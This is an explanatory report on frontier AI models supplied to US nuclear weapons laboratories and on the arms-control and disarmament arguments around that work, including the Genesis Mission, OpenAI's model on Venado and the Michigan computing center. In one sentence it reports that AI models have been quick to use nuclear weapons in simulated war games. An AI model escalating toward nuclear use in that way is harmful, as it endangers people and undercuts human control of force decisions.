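# Arms control and nonproliferation objections to AI in nuclear weapons laboratories

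## The weapons laboratories, their AI suppliers and the treaties at issue

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear warheads at three national laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. Since 2025, AI companies have supplied these laboratories with frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Disarmament advocates and some arms control scholars object that the models will speed up work on new and improved warheads, that such work strains a disarmament pledge the United States made in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and that rival states may see it as escalation. Laboratory, government and company officials reply that the country needs a reliable arsenal and that AI helps maintain one.

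### The laboratories and their two missions

Los Alamos and Livermore design the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia engineers most of the rest, including the components that arm and fire the weapon. Los Alamos also makes pits, the plutonium cores of a warhead's first stage, and the pace of pit production limits how fast the country can build new warheads. Joshua Keating visited Los Alamos in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. He reported that the laboratory had around 18,000 employees and had resumed making pits as part of a $1.7 trillion national modernization program.

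All three laboratories answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. NNSA maintains the arsenal and runs programs to keep other states and groups from getting nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Security* page presents weapons modernization and nonproliferation as parts of one mission, and in practice they are hard to separate. A physicist who can model an American warhead can also judge whether a foreign design would work, or help trace seized plutonium to its source. Both missions use the same supercomputers. So when a company announces that it is helping the laboratories with "nuclear security", the work could involve satellite images of a suspicious enrichment plant or a warhead.

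The United States conducted its last nuclear explosive test in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests since 1945. The laboratories have since relied on stockpile stewardship, which means keeping warheads safe and reliable through simulation, experiments and inspection, without nuclear explosive tests. Plutonium and other warhead materials age, so the laboratories have to work out whether a weapon full of decades-old parts would still perform. At one Los Alamos facility, giant x-ray machines make high-speed movies of mock weapon materials as they implode, Sarah Scoles writes in Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. The laboratories do much of the remaining work on supercomputers. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that his staff can give a simulated weapon whatever "disease" they want and then blow it up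 a thousand different ways. The laboratories use this work in certification, their formal judgment that a warhead will work as required. Data from the old tests are important because they are the only record of real nuclear explosions that the laboratories can check simulations against.

Warhead modernization means extending the life of existing warheads, altering them or replacing them with newly designed ones. The line between modernization and stewardship is unclear, which causes some of the dispute. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, suggested to Keating that AI might help find a high explosive that does not react when dropped, or components that are cheaper and easier to manufacture. Such an explosive makes a weapon safer but also changes its design, and components that are easier to manufacture are useful to anyone who wants more warheads sooner.

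NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, has described goals that go well beyond maintaining old warheads. In *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026), he writes that the government will use its new AI platform to improve warhead designs, discover new strategic materials and accelerate production. He also wants weapons beyond the "program of record", the set of warhead programs the government has already planned.

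### How the models arrived

The weapons laboratories were using machine learning well before the current deals. In 2019 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set up the Vidya project to unify several efforts funded by NNSA's simulation program. The project aimed, among other things, to make the design process more efficient and to better inform decisions about the stockpile. In May 2024 Sandia National Laboratories gave its employees an AI chat tool for sensitive but unclassified questions, the first of its kind in the nuclear security enterprise (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025). In 2025, for the first time, a private company's flagship model, built for the general market, was installed on a classified machine that the laboratories use for weapons research.

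OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 30, 2025) describes an agreement to put one of the company's reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before answering) on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos had installed the year before. OpenAI would work with Microsoft to deploy the model, and researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share it. Most of the uses OpenAI listed were civilian or defensive: basic science, disease, the power grid, energy, and the detection of biological and cyber threats. In a separate passage on nuclear work, OpenAI said the laboratories' program aims to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons around the world. It promised safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances and a "careful and selective review of use cases", but did not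 name any use it would refuse.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) published its own announcement the same day, emphasizing that the purpose was national security research and stating that Venado would move to a classified network. OpenAI's text did not mention the move.

In May 2025, according to Keating, OpenAI staff arrived at Los Alamos under armed guard, carrying the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without going through its maker. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to the classified network "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August. Researchers had used Venado for a broad mix of science, and the move cut off a number of those projects. From then on the machine was for national security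 work, and the laboratory's first example was the study of plutonium aging. Grider was surprised at how quickly people came to depend on the new tool.

The move also limits the review that OpenAI promised. Williams writes that the laboratories' classified computers are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, and that only the US government sees what a model produces there. A company can log and refuse requests when it serves a model over the internet, but not when the model runs on someone else's air-gapped machine. Any review must therefore go through the few employees with clearances, and outsiders cannot tell how thorough it is.

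OpenAI and the Energy Department signed a broader memorandum of understanding on December 18, 2025. It sets up a framework for sharing information and, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), leaves specific projects to later agreements. The Venado arrangement still seems to be in force in late 2026. In its August 2026 fact sheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, Los Alamos National Laboratory counts Venado's reasoning capabilities and its industry partnerships among its strengths.

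Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*, from July 2025, announced that about 10,000 scientists and staff at Livermore would get Claude, the company's model, after a pilot and a March trial day that some 3,200 people attended. This was an organization-wide subscription with standard corporate security features, and it did not involve physically carrying model weights to the lab. Anthropic named nuclear deterrence among the research areas that would benefit, but its more detailed list of what Livermore's teams were doing covers emergency response, fusion, advanced manufacturing, computational biology and code for supercomputers, and does not mention warheads. The company also worked with NNSA on a classifier to spot dangerous nuclear questions put to an AI model, work that belongs to the agency's nonproliferation side.

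On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. By March 5 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The order applied to Livermore, where Claude was by then available across the laboratory, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). In March, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology. The six months ended in late August, but it is unclear from the spokesperson's statement whether Livermore lost Claude for good, so Anthropic's standing there in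 late 2026 is uncertain.

### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which created the program that now ties these arrangements together (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The order puts the Department of Energy in charge of building one AI platform from the national laboratories' computers and the government's scientific data. Researchers can use the platform to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses. The White House compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

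Most of Genesis has no direct connection with warheads. By October 2026 it had a first-year cohort of 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The weapons laboratories' share is itself partly civilian. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reported that the two New Mexico laboratories would lead 13 projects on fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Horwath put the whole program at $5 billion, while Keating gave $320 million for the initiative as the department first announced it. Some complaints about Genesis concern money rather than weapons. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reported that Darío Gil, who heads the program, used its first anniversary partly to deny reports that his office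 was diverting research funds to Genesis.

But the department's first list of 26 challenges for Genesis included seven on nuclear weapons and national security, by Scoles's count. Going by her descriptions, three of these look outward. They concern detecting and responding to a nuclear or radiological attack, tracing radioactive material to its source, and spotting signs that such material is going somewhere it shouldn't. The other four concern the arsenal:

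- searching the archive of old test results, some of it still in handwritten notes and on film, for what it can teach about aging weapons and modernized ones
- automating the scheduling, steering and diagnostics of weapons experiments
- using AI in safety planning at hazardous production sites, so as to streamline production
- tightening the handoff between the people who design weapons and the people who make them

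Critics of modernization have most reason to notice the last of these, titled "Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence" in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. The later list, the department's *Genesis Mission*, has an item on "Accelerating Experimental, Design, Production, and Nuclear Deterrence Outcomes", which seems to include the experiments as well and makes speed the stated aim. A department fact sheet uses milder language, describing the national security part of Genesis as ensuring that the stockpile is safe and reliable and developing defense materials faster. Someone who reads only the fact sheet will think of stewardship rather than the new warheads that Williams brings to mind.

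In July 2026 NNSA (2026) announced plans for two more machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia's chips. Mission is for weapons research, and Vision is for less sensitive science, including the kind of work that was displaced when Venado moved to a classified network.

### What the record shows about weapons work

OpenAI's model runs on a classified supercomputer that all three weapons laboratories share, and Los Alamos moved the machine to its secure network so that staff could use it for weapons research. NNSA's administrator has written that the government will use Genesis to improve warhead designs. Los Alamos also wants to train frontier-class models on its weapons testing data and to speed up "all aspects of the weapons design, experiment, and production phases", according to its fact sheet, but that document is a pitch for funding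 and describes what sustained investment would allow.

Aires Tide, which NNSA (2026) announced in June, is the nearest thing to a finished product. It is a flight test vehicle that carries instruments through the air to record the heat and vibration a warhead would meet on the way to its target. NNSA's scientists designed it with AI, 3D-printed it and dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah. It is not a weapon, but Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* presents it as a sign that designers may one day create new weapons systems in far less time and at far less cost.

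Williams does not name the company whose model designed Aires Tide, but describes the model as a frontier commercial one, licensed to government laboratories with guardrails specially configured for national security uses. The computing took place on Venado and on El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer. OpenAI's models run on Venado, which suggests that OpenAI made the model but does not confirm it.

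Keating reports no case of a commercial model shaping a warhead bound for the stockpile. In June 2026 NNSA called Aires Tide, a test vehicle, the "first tangible demonstration" of the Genesis platform. An agency keen to show results would probably have chosen a warhead component instead if it had one, although secrecy could also explain the choice. Some of Los Alamos's nuclear data is so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it on physical media, off any accessible network, in a tape library that Grider showed Keating through a window, so the popular picture of a chatbot that has read every bomb design is exaggerated. Livermore's subscription to Claude shows only that people who work on warheads had access to it, as did thousands of other people.

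The evidence indicates that the laboratories use the suppliers' models for weapons research and that NNSA plans to use AI for warhead design. How far NNSA has progressed is not public.

### Warhead research and the launch decision

Most public worry about AI and nuclear weapons concerns command and control rather than the laboratories' work. Command and control consists of the sensors, communications and procedures through which a president would learn of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. People fear that an AI system will launch the weapons or persuade a frightened human to launch them. Herbert Lin, a scholar of international security at Stanford University, told Scoles that nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants an AI system to decide on a launch. He places the possible uses of AI on a "stupid-benign spectrum", with launch decisions at the stupid end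 and a grammar checker for a policy memo at the benign end. Genesis's weapons work falls somewhere between. Williams acknowledges reports that AI models have been quick to use nuclear weapons in simulated war games, but holds that designing and building warheads is separate from using them, a decision that belongs to the president alone.

Using AI in the weapons laboratories is different from using it in launch decisions, and treating the two as one causes a good deal of confusion. The objections to laboratory use concern what kind of weapons the country builds, how quickly, and how other countries respond. These objections would stand even if humans kept perfect control of every launch decision, so a promise to keep humans in charge of launch does not answer them.

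Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that an AI supplier can seek limits on its model's role in the use of force while openly supporting a weapons laboratory's nuclear work. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude to employ weapons, nuclear or conventional, without human involvement, or for mass domestic surveillance. Salem notes that one argument was over whether Claude could help shoot down a missile heading for the United States. Meanwhile, Anthropic had publicly listed nuclear deterrence among the things Claude did for Livermore.

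The separation is not perfect. The Genesis challenge on nuclear attacks would have AI combine sensor data, simulations and intelligence to help officials detect and respond to an attack, which brings laboratory research close to the information a president would act on. Lin was warning about cases like this when he told Scoles that many people treat AI as an oracle that can tell them the truth, "and it can't".

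### The treaties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspections. In return, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology and the commitment in Article VI, which obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

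Arms control specialists use "horizontal proliferation" for the spread of nuclear weapons, or the knowledge to make them, to more states or groups. "Vertical proliferation" is the growth or improvement of existing arsenals. NNSA's nonproliferation programs deal with the horizontal kind. Non-nuclear states have long complained that the five nuclear-weapon states under the Nonproliferation Treaty hold them strictly to their side of the agreement while improving their own weapons. The use of AI in the weapons laboratories gives them another reason to complain.

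The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force, and the United States has signed it without ratifying it. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bans nuclear weapons outright for its members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The parties disagree on four questions. The first is whether AI shortens warhead programs, since pit production and factory capacity may set the pace however fast designers work. The second is whether faster modernization breaches Article VI or only disappoints states that hoped for more from it. The third is whether better simulation could remove the last reasons for a nuclear explosion or could produce designs so new that someone insists on testing one. The fourth is how other states will react. Russia or China may see the partnerships as a threat and respond in kind,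 an example of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own security make another feel less secure. Other countries, or groups within them, may find that nuclear weapons have become more attractive or easier to make.

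## The disarmament advocates' case against supplying the laboratories

Disarmament advocates object to AI in the weapons laboratories mainly because they expect it to lead to new warheads. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The laboratories' main work is nuclear weapons, whatever else they do.
2. Better tools widen the range of warheads that the laboratories can design and certify.
3. When new warheads become easier to design, officials will ask for more of them.
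4. New American warheads give other nuclear states a reason to build their own.
5. Anyone who knowingly supplies the tools shares responsibility for the result.

No single advocate makes the whole argument. The groups that monitor the laboratories have written mostly about the weapons work and its pace. The claim about suppliers comes mainly from advocates in Michigan, where the state's largest university plans to build a computing center for Los Alamos.

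### Better tools and new warheads

Los Alamos requested $5.79 billion for 2026, with 84 percent for nuclear weapons and $40 million for "science", according to 404 Media's *A Small Town Is Fighting a $1.2 Billion AI Datacenter*. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, puts the weapons share of that laboratory's 2027 request at roughly 89 percent, and concludes that Livermore's AI work must be mostly about weapons too. The budget figures don't establish this, because they don't measure how much of the computing is for weapons, and Livermore's weapons money also pays for giant lasers and research on explosives.

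Livermore will lead ten projects under the Genesis Mission, on subjects such as particle physics, precision manufacturing and quantum technology, and will take part in 19 more. Tri-Valley CAREs argues that even such basic science strengthens the staff, computers and facilities that weapons designers rely on. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Livermore researcher who now studies AI law, similarly told Scientific American that researchers can also use a particle accelerator to study how particles behave inside a weapon. The advocates hardly need the budget figures to connect OpenAI's model to weapons work, because Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network so that staff could use it for weapons research.

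Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog in Albuquerque, attended the nuclear weapons contractors' annual summit in January 2026. His account appears in the group's *U.S. nuclear warhead agency to "go fast" to fill "deterrence gaps"* (2026). By his account, NNSA intends to use AI in every part of warhead design and production and has already begun. It expects the time to design and develop a new weapon to fall by a factor of two or three. Los Alamos and Livermore both reported at the summit that they had made their warhead design calculations 20 times faster.

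These are notes by Mello, a critic, on officials' speeches, and he complains of a "frustrating absence of hard documentation". The notes don't make clear how much of the twentyfold gain came from AI, let alone from a commercial model. Faster calculation also wouldn't necessarily speed up warhead production, since factory capacity may be the limit.

Mello also heard that several new weapons were in early development and that two were before the Nuclear Weapons Council, the interagency body that would approve them. Some are for hard and deeply buried targets. NNSA might make a few weapons at a time for particular purposes, to fill what officials call "deterrence gaps". This is the best support for the advocates' claim about demand, because a small batch for a single purpose is much easier to justify if each design doesn't take a large team of physicists many years.

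Still, the officials gave strategic reasons for wanting new weapons. One senior NNSA executive spoke of a possible war with China this decade. People who expect such a war would want new warheads with or without AI, so AI is more likely to help them get those warheads than to make them want them.

Two physicists who know stockpile stewardship well share part of the advocates' worry. Dylan Spaulding works at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, and Stewart Prager is a professor at Princeton. *U-M's proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization* (Epperson, 2026) reported Spaulding's view that stewardship was now introducing a new design to the arsenal for the first time. Prager said that the program's early documents ruled out new capabilities, but that research has since improved so much that the country can use stewardship data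 to develop new weapons. He called this "proliferative" and said it helps feed an arms race. Their concern is with computing in general rather than chatbots, and AI makes it more pressing to the extent that it makes the computing more useful.

### Who objects to the AI itself

Opposition to warhead modernization is much older and broader than opposition to AI in the laboratories. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), for example, wants to eliminate nuclear weapons, so its members would presumably not want anyone to help design them, but that general position is not a judgment on what OpenAI or Anthropic has agreed to do. Nuclear Watch New Mexico disputes officials' claims that Los Alamos has moved on from nuclear weapons to a broader "national security" mission, but that argument is not about AI.

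Tri-Valley CAREs objects to AI specifically, and its main concern is oversight. Environmental reviews, public meetings and records requests are already slow. If AI speeds up the weapons work but the public's means of checking it don't change, more of that work will go ahead before anyone outside the laboratories can question it. The group adds that laboratories may come to rely on classified data and proprietary software that reviewers cannot inspect.

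Another objection is that AI could endanger laboratory workers. An AI summary that misses a hazard could lead a manager to approve the wrong protective equipment for a job near radiation or high explosives. Felicia Ziomek makes this point in *Letter to the Editor, Pleasanton Weekly*, which Tri-Valley CAREs has posted, writing that officials talk as though faster always means better and that at a nuclear weapons laboratory "it does not".

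The Energy Department could meet most of these objections without giving up any warheads. Tri-Valley CAREs asks it to disclose which companies are taking part in Genesis, set clear standards for when staff may not use AI, and have an independent party check the results. Supporters of modernization could agree to all of these requests. Mello's complaint about secrecy is harder to satisfy. He believes NNSA is keeping most of its plans from both Congress and the public, and he expects new weapons to go into design and production without any debate. He also says Congress "largely rubber-stamps warhead budgets", so releasing the plans might not lead to a serious review.

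Neither group names an AI supplier in these statements. They criticize NNSA and the laboratories but don't address whether OpenAI should have refused to supply them. Opponents of the Michigan project have had to consider whether a supplier should refuse, because the supplier there is a public university whose students, staff and neighbors expect a say.

### The computing center in Ypsilanti Township

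The University of Michigan announced the center in December 2024 and at first described it as an "AI research facility" that would help Los Alamos scientists with national security problems, according to *AI as a War Issue, War as a Workers' Issue*, from the American Association of University Professors. The center would cost $1.25 billion and contain two separate computer centers. Los Alamos would have 85 percent of the floor space, according to Rohde (2026) in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs*. The university has to raise $850 million, partly through financing it arranges. Los Alamos would contribute $300 million, and the state legislature has granted $100 million. Rohde, a historian at the university's school of public policy, writes that Los Alamos is running out of space and water for big computers in New Mexico.

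The university is in much the same position as an AI company. It would provide a weapons laboratory with a general-purpose resource, a building with enough power to run the next generation of supercomputers, and most of the work inside would be classified.

Opponents object both to the weapons research and to what the building would do to the area. In October 2025 the council of Ypsilanti, a small city almost surrounded by the township of the same name, voted to oppose the center because of "its connections to nuclear weapons modernization and potential environmental harms". Amber Fellows, the councilmember who led the effort, has family in Japan and told 404 Media that she had thought most people wanted nuclear weapons "drawn down as fast as possible". The petition *Stop the University of Michigan–Los Alamos Computing Facility in Ypsilanti Township* comes closest to the advocates' argument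 about tools. The university says nobody will build weapons at the site, and the signers reply that weapons research no longer depends only on factories and test sites.

Moving the center elsewhere would not settle every objection. "It should not be built anywhere," Nathan Kim, a doctoral student who organizes for the university's graduate employees' union, told Epperson. *No Center for Weapons Research Facility in Washtenaw County* mentions the weapons research but asks for the project's "reconsideration and relocation", so a move might well satisfy its signers.

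It would also meet much of the township government's case. In March 2026 the township board unanimously opposed a Los Alamos nuclear research facility anywhere in the township. 404 Media's *Tiny Township Fears Iran Drone Strikes Because of New Nuclear Weapons Datacenter* reported that the township's attorney, Douglas Winters, has argued that the center would put "a big bulls eye target" on the community. Prager and Spaulding think this is unlikely. Someone could also fear an attack on Ypsilanti without objecting to Los Alamos designing new warheads in New Mexico.

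The campaign focuses heavily on water, power and land, partly because local government has some leverage over them. The university is exempt from local zoning and pays no property tax. In April the area's utility authority stopped approving water and sewer service for data centers for 12 months, according to Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information*, and the university responded by threatening legal action. In August the township passed a six-month moratorium on major electrical infrastructure, which 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium* described as a delaying tactic. Because a township has no power over the country's warheads, its use of utility measures is little evidence of whether residents care more about water or about nuclear weapons. The United Tribes of Michigan raised a separate concern about the land in an October resolution, which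 warned of burial sites in the area and asked for consultation before any development. The university says a preliminary search found no artifacts at the site.

The university and Los Alamos have mostly answered the weapons objection by saying that nobody will make weapons at the site. University president Grasso and Los Alamos director Thom Mason wrote to Representative Debbie Dingell in July that the site would have no nuclear materials and no manufacturing of any kind (Grasso 2026). They called computer modeling "fundamentally different" from producing or testing weapons. In the same letter, they said it would be "reasonable to assume" that computers paid for from the laboratory's budget contribute to nuclear security.

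Los Alamos had already confirmed in January that it would use its part of the center for nuclear weapons research. A spokesperson then said the work would include research on plutonium pits, according to *Proposed UMich computing center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (Salem, 2026). The denial about manufacturing is therefore true but irrelevant to anyone who objects to the design of new weapons.

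The university's better reply is that the work is stewardship of old warheads. It told Michigan Public (2026) that the center's nuclear role would be limited to "computational modeling for nuclear stewardship". But Steve Ceccio, who leads the project, did not accept Prager and Spaulding's distinction between maintaining existing weapons and designing new ones. "It's all a continuum of activities," he told Epperson. If he is right, the university can't promise that its computers will be used only to maintain existing weapons.

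The university has made some concessions on local matters. It is paying for a dedicated electrical substation, and it has looked at closed-loop cooling and reclaimed wastewater to reduce water demand, which could reach 650,000 gallons a day. It has also promised the Ypsilanti area $5 million over five years. It has offered nothing comparable on weapons, and it is hard to see what it could offer without losing the building's main tenant.

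On November 19, 2026, the university's regents voted seven to one to approve $785 million in construction costs. Paul Brown, who cast the no vote, had complained in August that the university had failed to talk properly with the people most affected. *'We don't want your community benefits'* (Allnutt, 2026) reported that the township held a panel on the evening of the vote, where Jay Coghlan, the director of Nuclear Watch New Mexico, presented and officials promised to use every legal means to stop the project. Winters argues that the university has stretched its constitutional independence too far. Democrats in the state House have introduced a bill to end the university's power to bypass local zoning when it buys land.

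Federal budget decisions may threaten the project more than the township does. In *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026), a Los Alamos spokesperson said that any work would need a separate agreement and that the classified computing center "is not currently in the out years' NNSA budget profile". The regents have approved most of the cost of the building, but its main user has not yet committed any money to it. Construction should start in late 2027, when both moratoriums will have expired unless they are extended, and the university plans to open the center in 2031.

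### Complicity

Rohde gives the most developed argument about what a supplier takes on. She claims that the partnership ties the whole university to the weapons program, including researchers who use their part of the center to study cancer or storms. She also expects the money to change what people study. Scholars who want funding learn to describe their work in terms the sponsor likes, a practice that Cold War defense officials called "painting projects blue".

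She takes much of her evidence from the Willow Run Laboratories, a largely classified military research center that the University of Michigan set up in 1946. In the 1950s a faculty committee reported that it could not "agree on any basic justification" for the university's involvement. The committee considered ending it but decided the money was too good to give up. University officials with security clearances did at least review the laboratories' contracts. The new center would have less supervision, since officials admit that the university will probably not know what Los Alamos is doing in its part of the building.

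The complicity argument applies to companies as well as universities. The arguments about a university's purpose don't apply to a company, which has no duty to publish its research or teach students. We ordinarily hold people partly responsible for an act they helped with if they knew roughly what it was and could have declined. OpenAI agreed to put its model on a machine that Los Alamos planned to move to a classified network. It knew that the laboratory designs warheads and was free to refuse. It also promised to review how the model is used, so it claims some knowledge of those uses. The case against Anthropic is weaker because Livermore's subscription was for general use, although Anthropic advertised its value for nuclear deterrence.

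One objection is that refusing would change nothing, because a competitor could have taken OpenAI's place if it had turned Los Alamos down. Geoff Fairchild, of Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, pointed out to Vox that much AI development now happens in open source, so the laboratories could also set up a model without asking its maker. This weakens the claim that any one supplier speeds up the arms race, but it is less effective against someone like Kim, who says that union members "refuse to have our livelihoods and our labor be part of this project". A person can decline to take part in something they think is wrong even if it will happen anyway, much as a doctor who opposes executions can refuse to supervise one.

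The more serious limit is that the charge of complicity depends on the earlier steps in the argument. Those who help build new warheads share some of the blame if the weapons make nuclear war more likely, but deserve some credit if they deter attacks. Calling a supplier complicit therefore won't persuade anyone who thinks the arsenal keeps the peace, and advocates still have to show that the weapons make war more likely.

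### Would investors count an AI company as a weapons producer?

Some disarmament groups have tried to make avoiding complicity a rule for investors. ICAN and PAX, a Dutch peace organization, have campaigned for banks and pension funds to stop financing companies that produce nuclear weapons. The companies they target usually build missiles, submarines or warhead parts, or run weapons plants for the government. An AI company is not much like these companies, but whether it counts as a producer depends on how broadly the term is defined.

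A fund that excludes only companies that make nuclear weapons, or components designed specifically for them, would almost certainly not exclude OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither makes a part that goes into a warhead, and both sell much the same product to schools and hospitals. A fund that also excludes companies that provide services for weapons development could plausibly exclude OpenAI because of the Venado agreement. The case would be stronger against whichever company's model NNSA used to design the Aires Tide test vehicle, because the special guardrails on that version make it look more like a product made for the purpose. Anthropic's subscription at Livermore would be a marginal case even under this broader rule.

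The wider definition would be hard to apply because it would also cover the companies that make the laboratories' chips and computers, and probably Microsoft, OpenAI's partner on the Venado supercomputer in New Mexico. A pension fund can easily exclude a missile maker, but excluding Nvidia and Microsoft would change its returns, and few trustees would accept that over Venado.

### The precedent of chip and computer makers

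AI companies can also reply that general-purpose suppliers have served the weapons laboratories from the start. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI appealed to a "long-standing tradition" of government working with private industry when it announced its agreement in 2025. That tradition dates to the Manhattan Project, when physicists at Los Alamos raced IBM punch-card machines against people with desk calculators, and the machines won because they didn't get tired. The laboratory installed a Cray-1, one of the first supercomputers, in 1976. Nvidia supplied about 3,480 of the chips in Venado. Stanford security scholar Herbert Lin told Scientific American that AI is "just another way of doing computers".

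As a defense of the practice, however, this history shows only that it is normal. Advocates who think the arms race was a mistake will not be reassured that IBM and Cray helped with it. Some early suppliers also provided more than general-purpose products. DuPont, a chemical company, did much of the work of producing plutonium at Hanford in Washington state, where the government is still cleaning up the waste.

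Chip makers also now tailor products to particular customers rather than just selling the same goods to everyone. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, an Nvidia director described the company's part in Mission and Vision, the two supercomputers planned for Los Alamos, as "codesign work" with the laboratory. NNSA's administrator used the same word in Exchange Monitor's *NNSA announces new supercomputer plans for Los Alamos* (2026). Nvidia knows that Mission is for weapons research and is adapting the product for that purpose, so on the advocates' own reasoning it bears at least as much responsibility as OpenAI. Critics who single out AI companies need to explain why chip makers should be held less responsible.

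Disarmament advocates can argue that supplying an AI model differs from supplying chips in two ways. A chip carries out the calculations that a physicist sets up, while an AI model can suggest which design to try next, which involves its maker more directly in designing the weapon. The suppliers also differ in how much control they take on, since chip makers don't normally ask what a laboratory will calculate, whereas OpenAI promised to review how the laboratories use its model.

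Suppliers may also have more bargaining power than they did in 1943, when IBM was hardly in a position to set conditions on weapons work. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". Laboratories that once told industry what to build now adapt what it has built for everyone else. An AI company that refused warhead design but allowed other work would give up some business, but the laboratories would have reason to listen.

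## The case made by laboratory, government and company officials

OpenAI and Anthropic have said little about why they supply the weapons laboratories. The people who argue most openly for using AI on nuclear weapons run the laboratories or NNSA. Between them, officials and companies make four claims: that a credible arsenal prevents war and reassures allies, that the same laboratories stop nuclear smuggling and terrorism, that rivals will use AI in their own weapons programs anyway, and that government access to the models lets experts find dangers in them. The companies rely mostly on the claims about smuggling and model safety. Only the claims about deterrence and rivals could justify designing new warheads, and NNSA and the laboratory directors are the ones who mostly make them.

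### A credible deterrent

Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, thinks the United States uses its nuclear weapons every day to deter other states from starting wars, even though none has been detonated in war since 1945. His example is that Soviet tanks never came through the Fulda Gap, the expected invasion route into West Germany. Mason (2026) argues in *Nuclear Security in the 21st Century* that the threat works only if the other side believes it and that bluffing would be very risky, so the laboratories must make sure the warheads are reliable.

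Mason's argument supports stockpile stewardship, and someone could accept all of it without wanting new weapons. An AI model that helps physicists judge how plutonium ages makes the existing deterrent more credible.

In April 2026, NNSA administrator Brandon Williams told a House subcommittee that the United States faces two near-peer nuclear adversaries for the first time. China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and has repeatedly refused to join talks on strategic stability, according to his *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026). Williams wants new weapons that deter both adversaries and reassure American allies, who might otherwise doubt that the United States would protect them.

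He was blunter that spring at a symposium that the three laboratories hosted. In *Remarks at SW21*, Williams (2026) said that most of the current warhead plan is more than a decade old and that the country has little time to field new systems that could influence its adversaries' decisions. He complained that the B61-12 bomb took from 2008 to 2021 to reach its first production unit. A new NNSA team aims to field weapons within five years instead of ten or more, and to provide two new nuclear capabilities by 2028. Williams called AI central to NNSA's future and said that the agency would spend $600 million on it this year.

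Williams's argument that deterrence requires new warheads depends on the present arsenal having gaps that a rival would exploit, and on new weapons closing them in time. He mostly asserts both points, citing a growing bipartisan consensus in Congress. Mason comes closer to giving a reason. He says deterrence between two countries is stable at almost any level of spending once each has enough weapons to survive a first strike and retaliate. With three countries, each has to ask whether it must deter the other two at once, and may conclude that it needs a larger force. This argument concerns the number of weapons more than their design. Mason also points out that stability is hard to achieve if all three countries reason this way, which is close to what the critics fear.

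Mason also defends weapons that are more accurate and less powerful. He finds it strange that anyone would object to less collateral damage, and he thinks a more militarily effective weapon is a better deterrent. Critics worry that leaders would find a small nuclear weapon easier to use, but Mason replies that using one would still be the hardest decision any leader could face. He may be right, but a low-yield weapon is supposed to deter partly because rivals believe a president would be more willing to use it. If the decision is just as hard with a small weapon, the threat to use one is not much more believable.

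### Nonproliferation work at the same laboratories

When OpenAI announced the Venado agreement in January 2025, it justified the agreement by describing the laboratories' nuclear program as an effort to reduce the risk of war and secure dangerous materials. It called this use of its models "highly consequential" and said it was critical for the company to support it.

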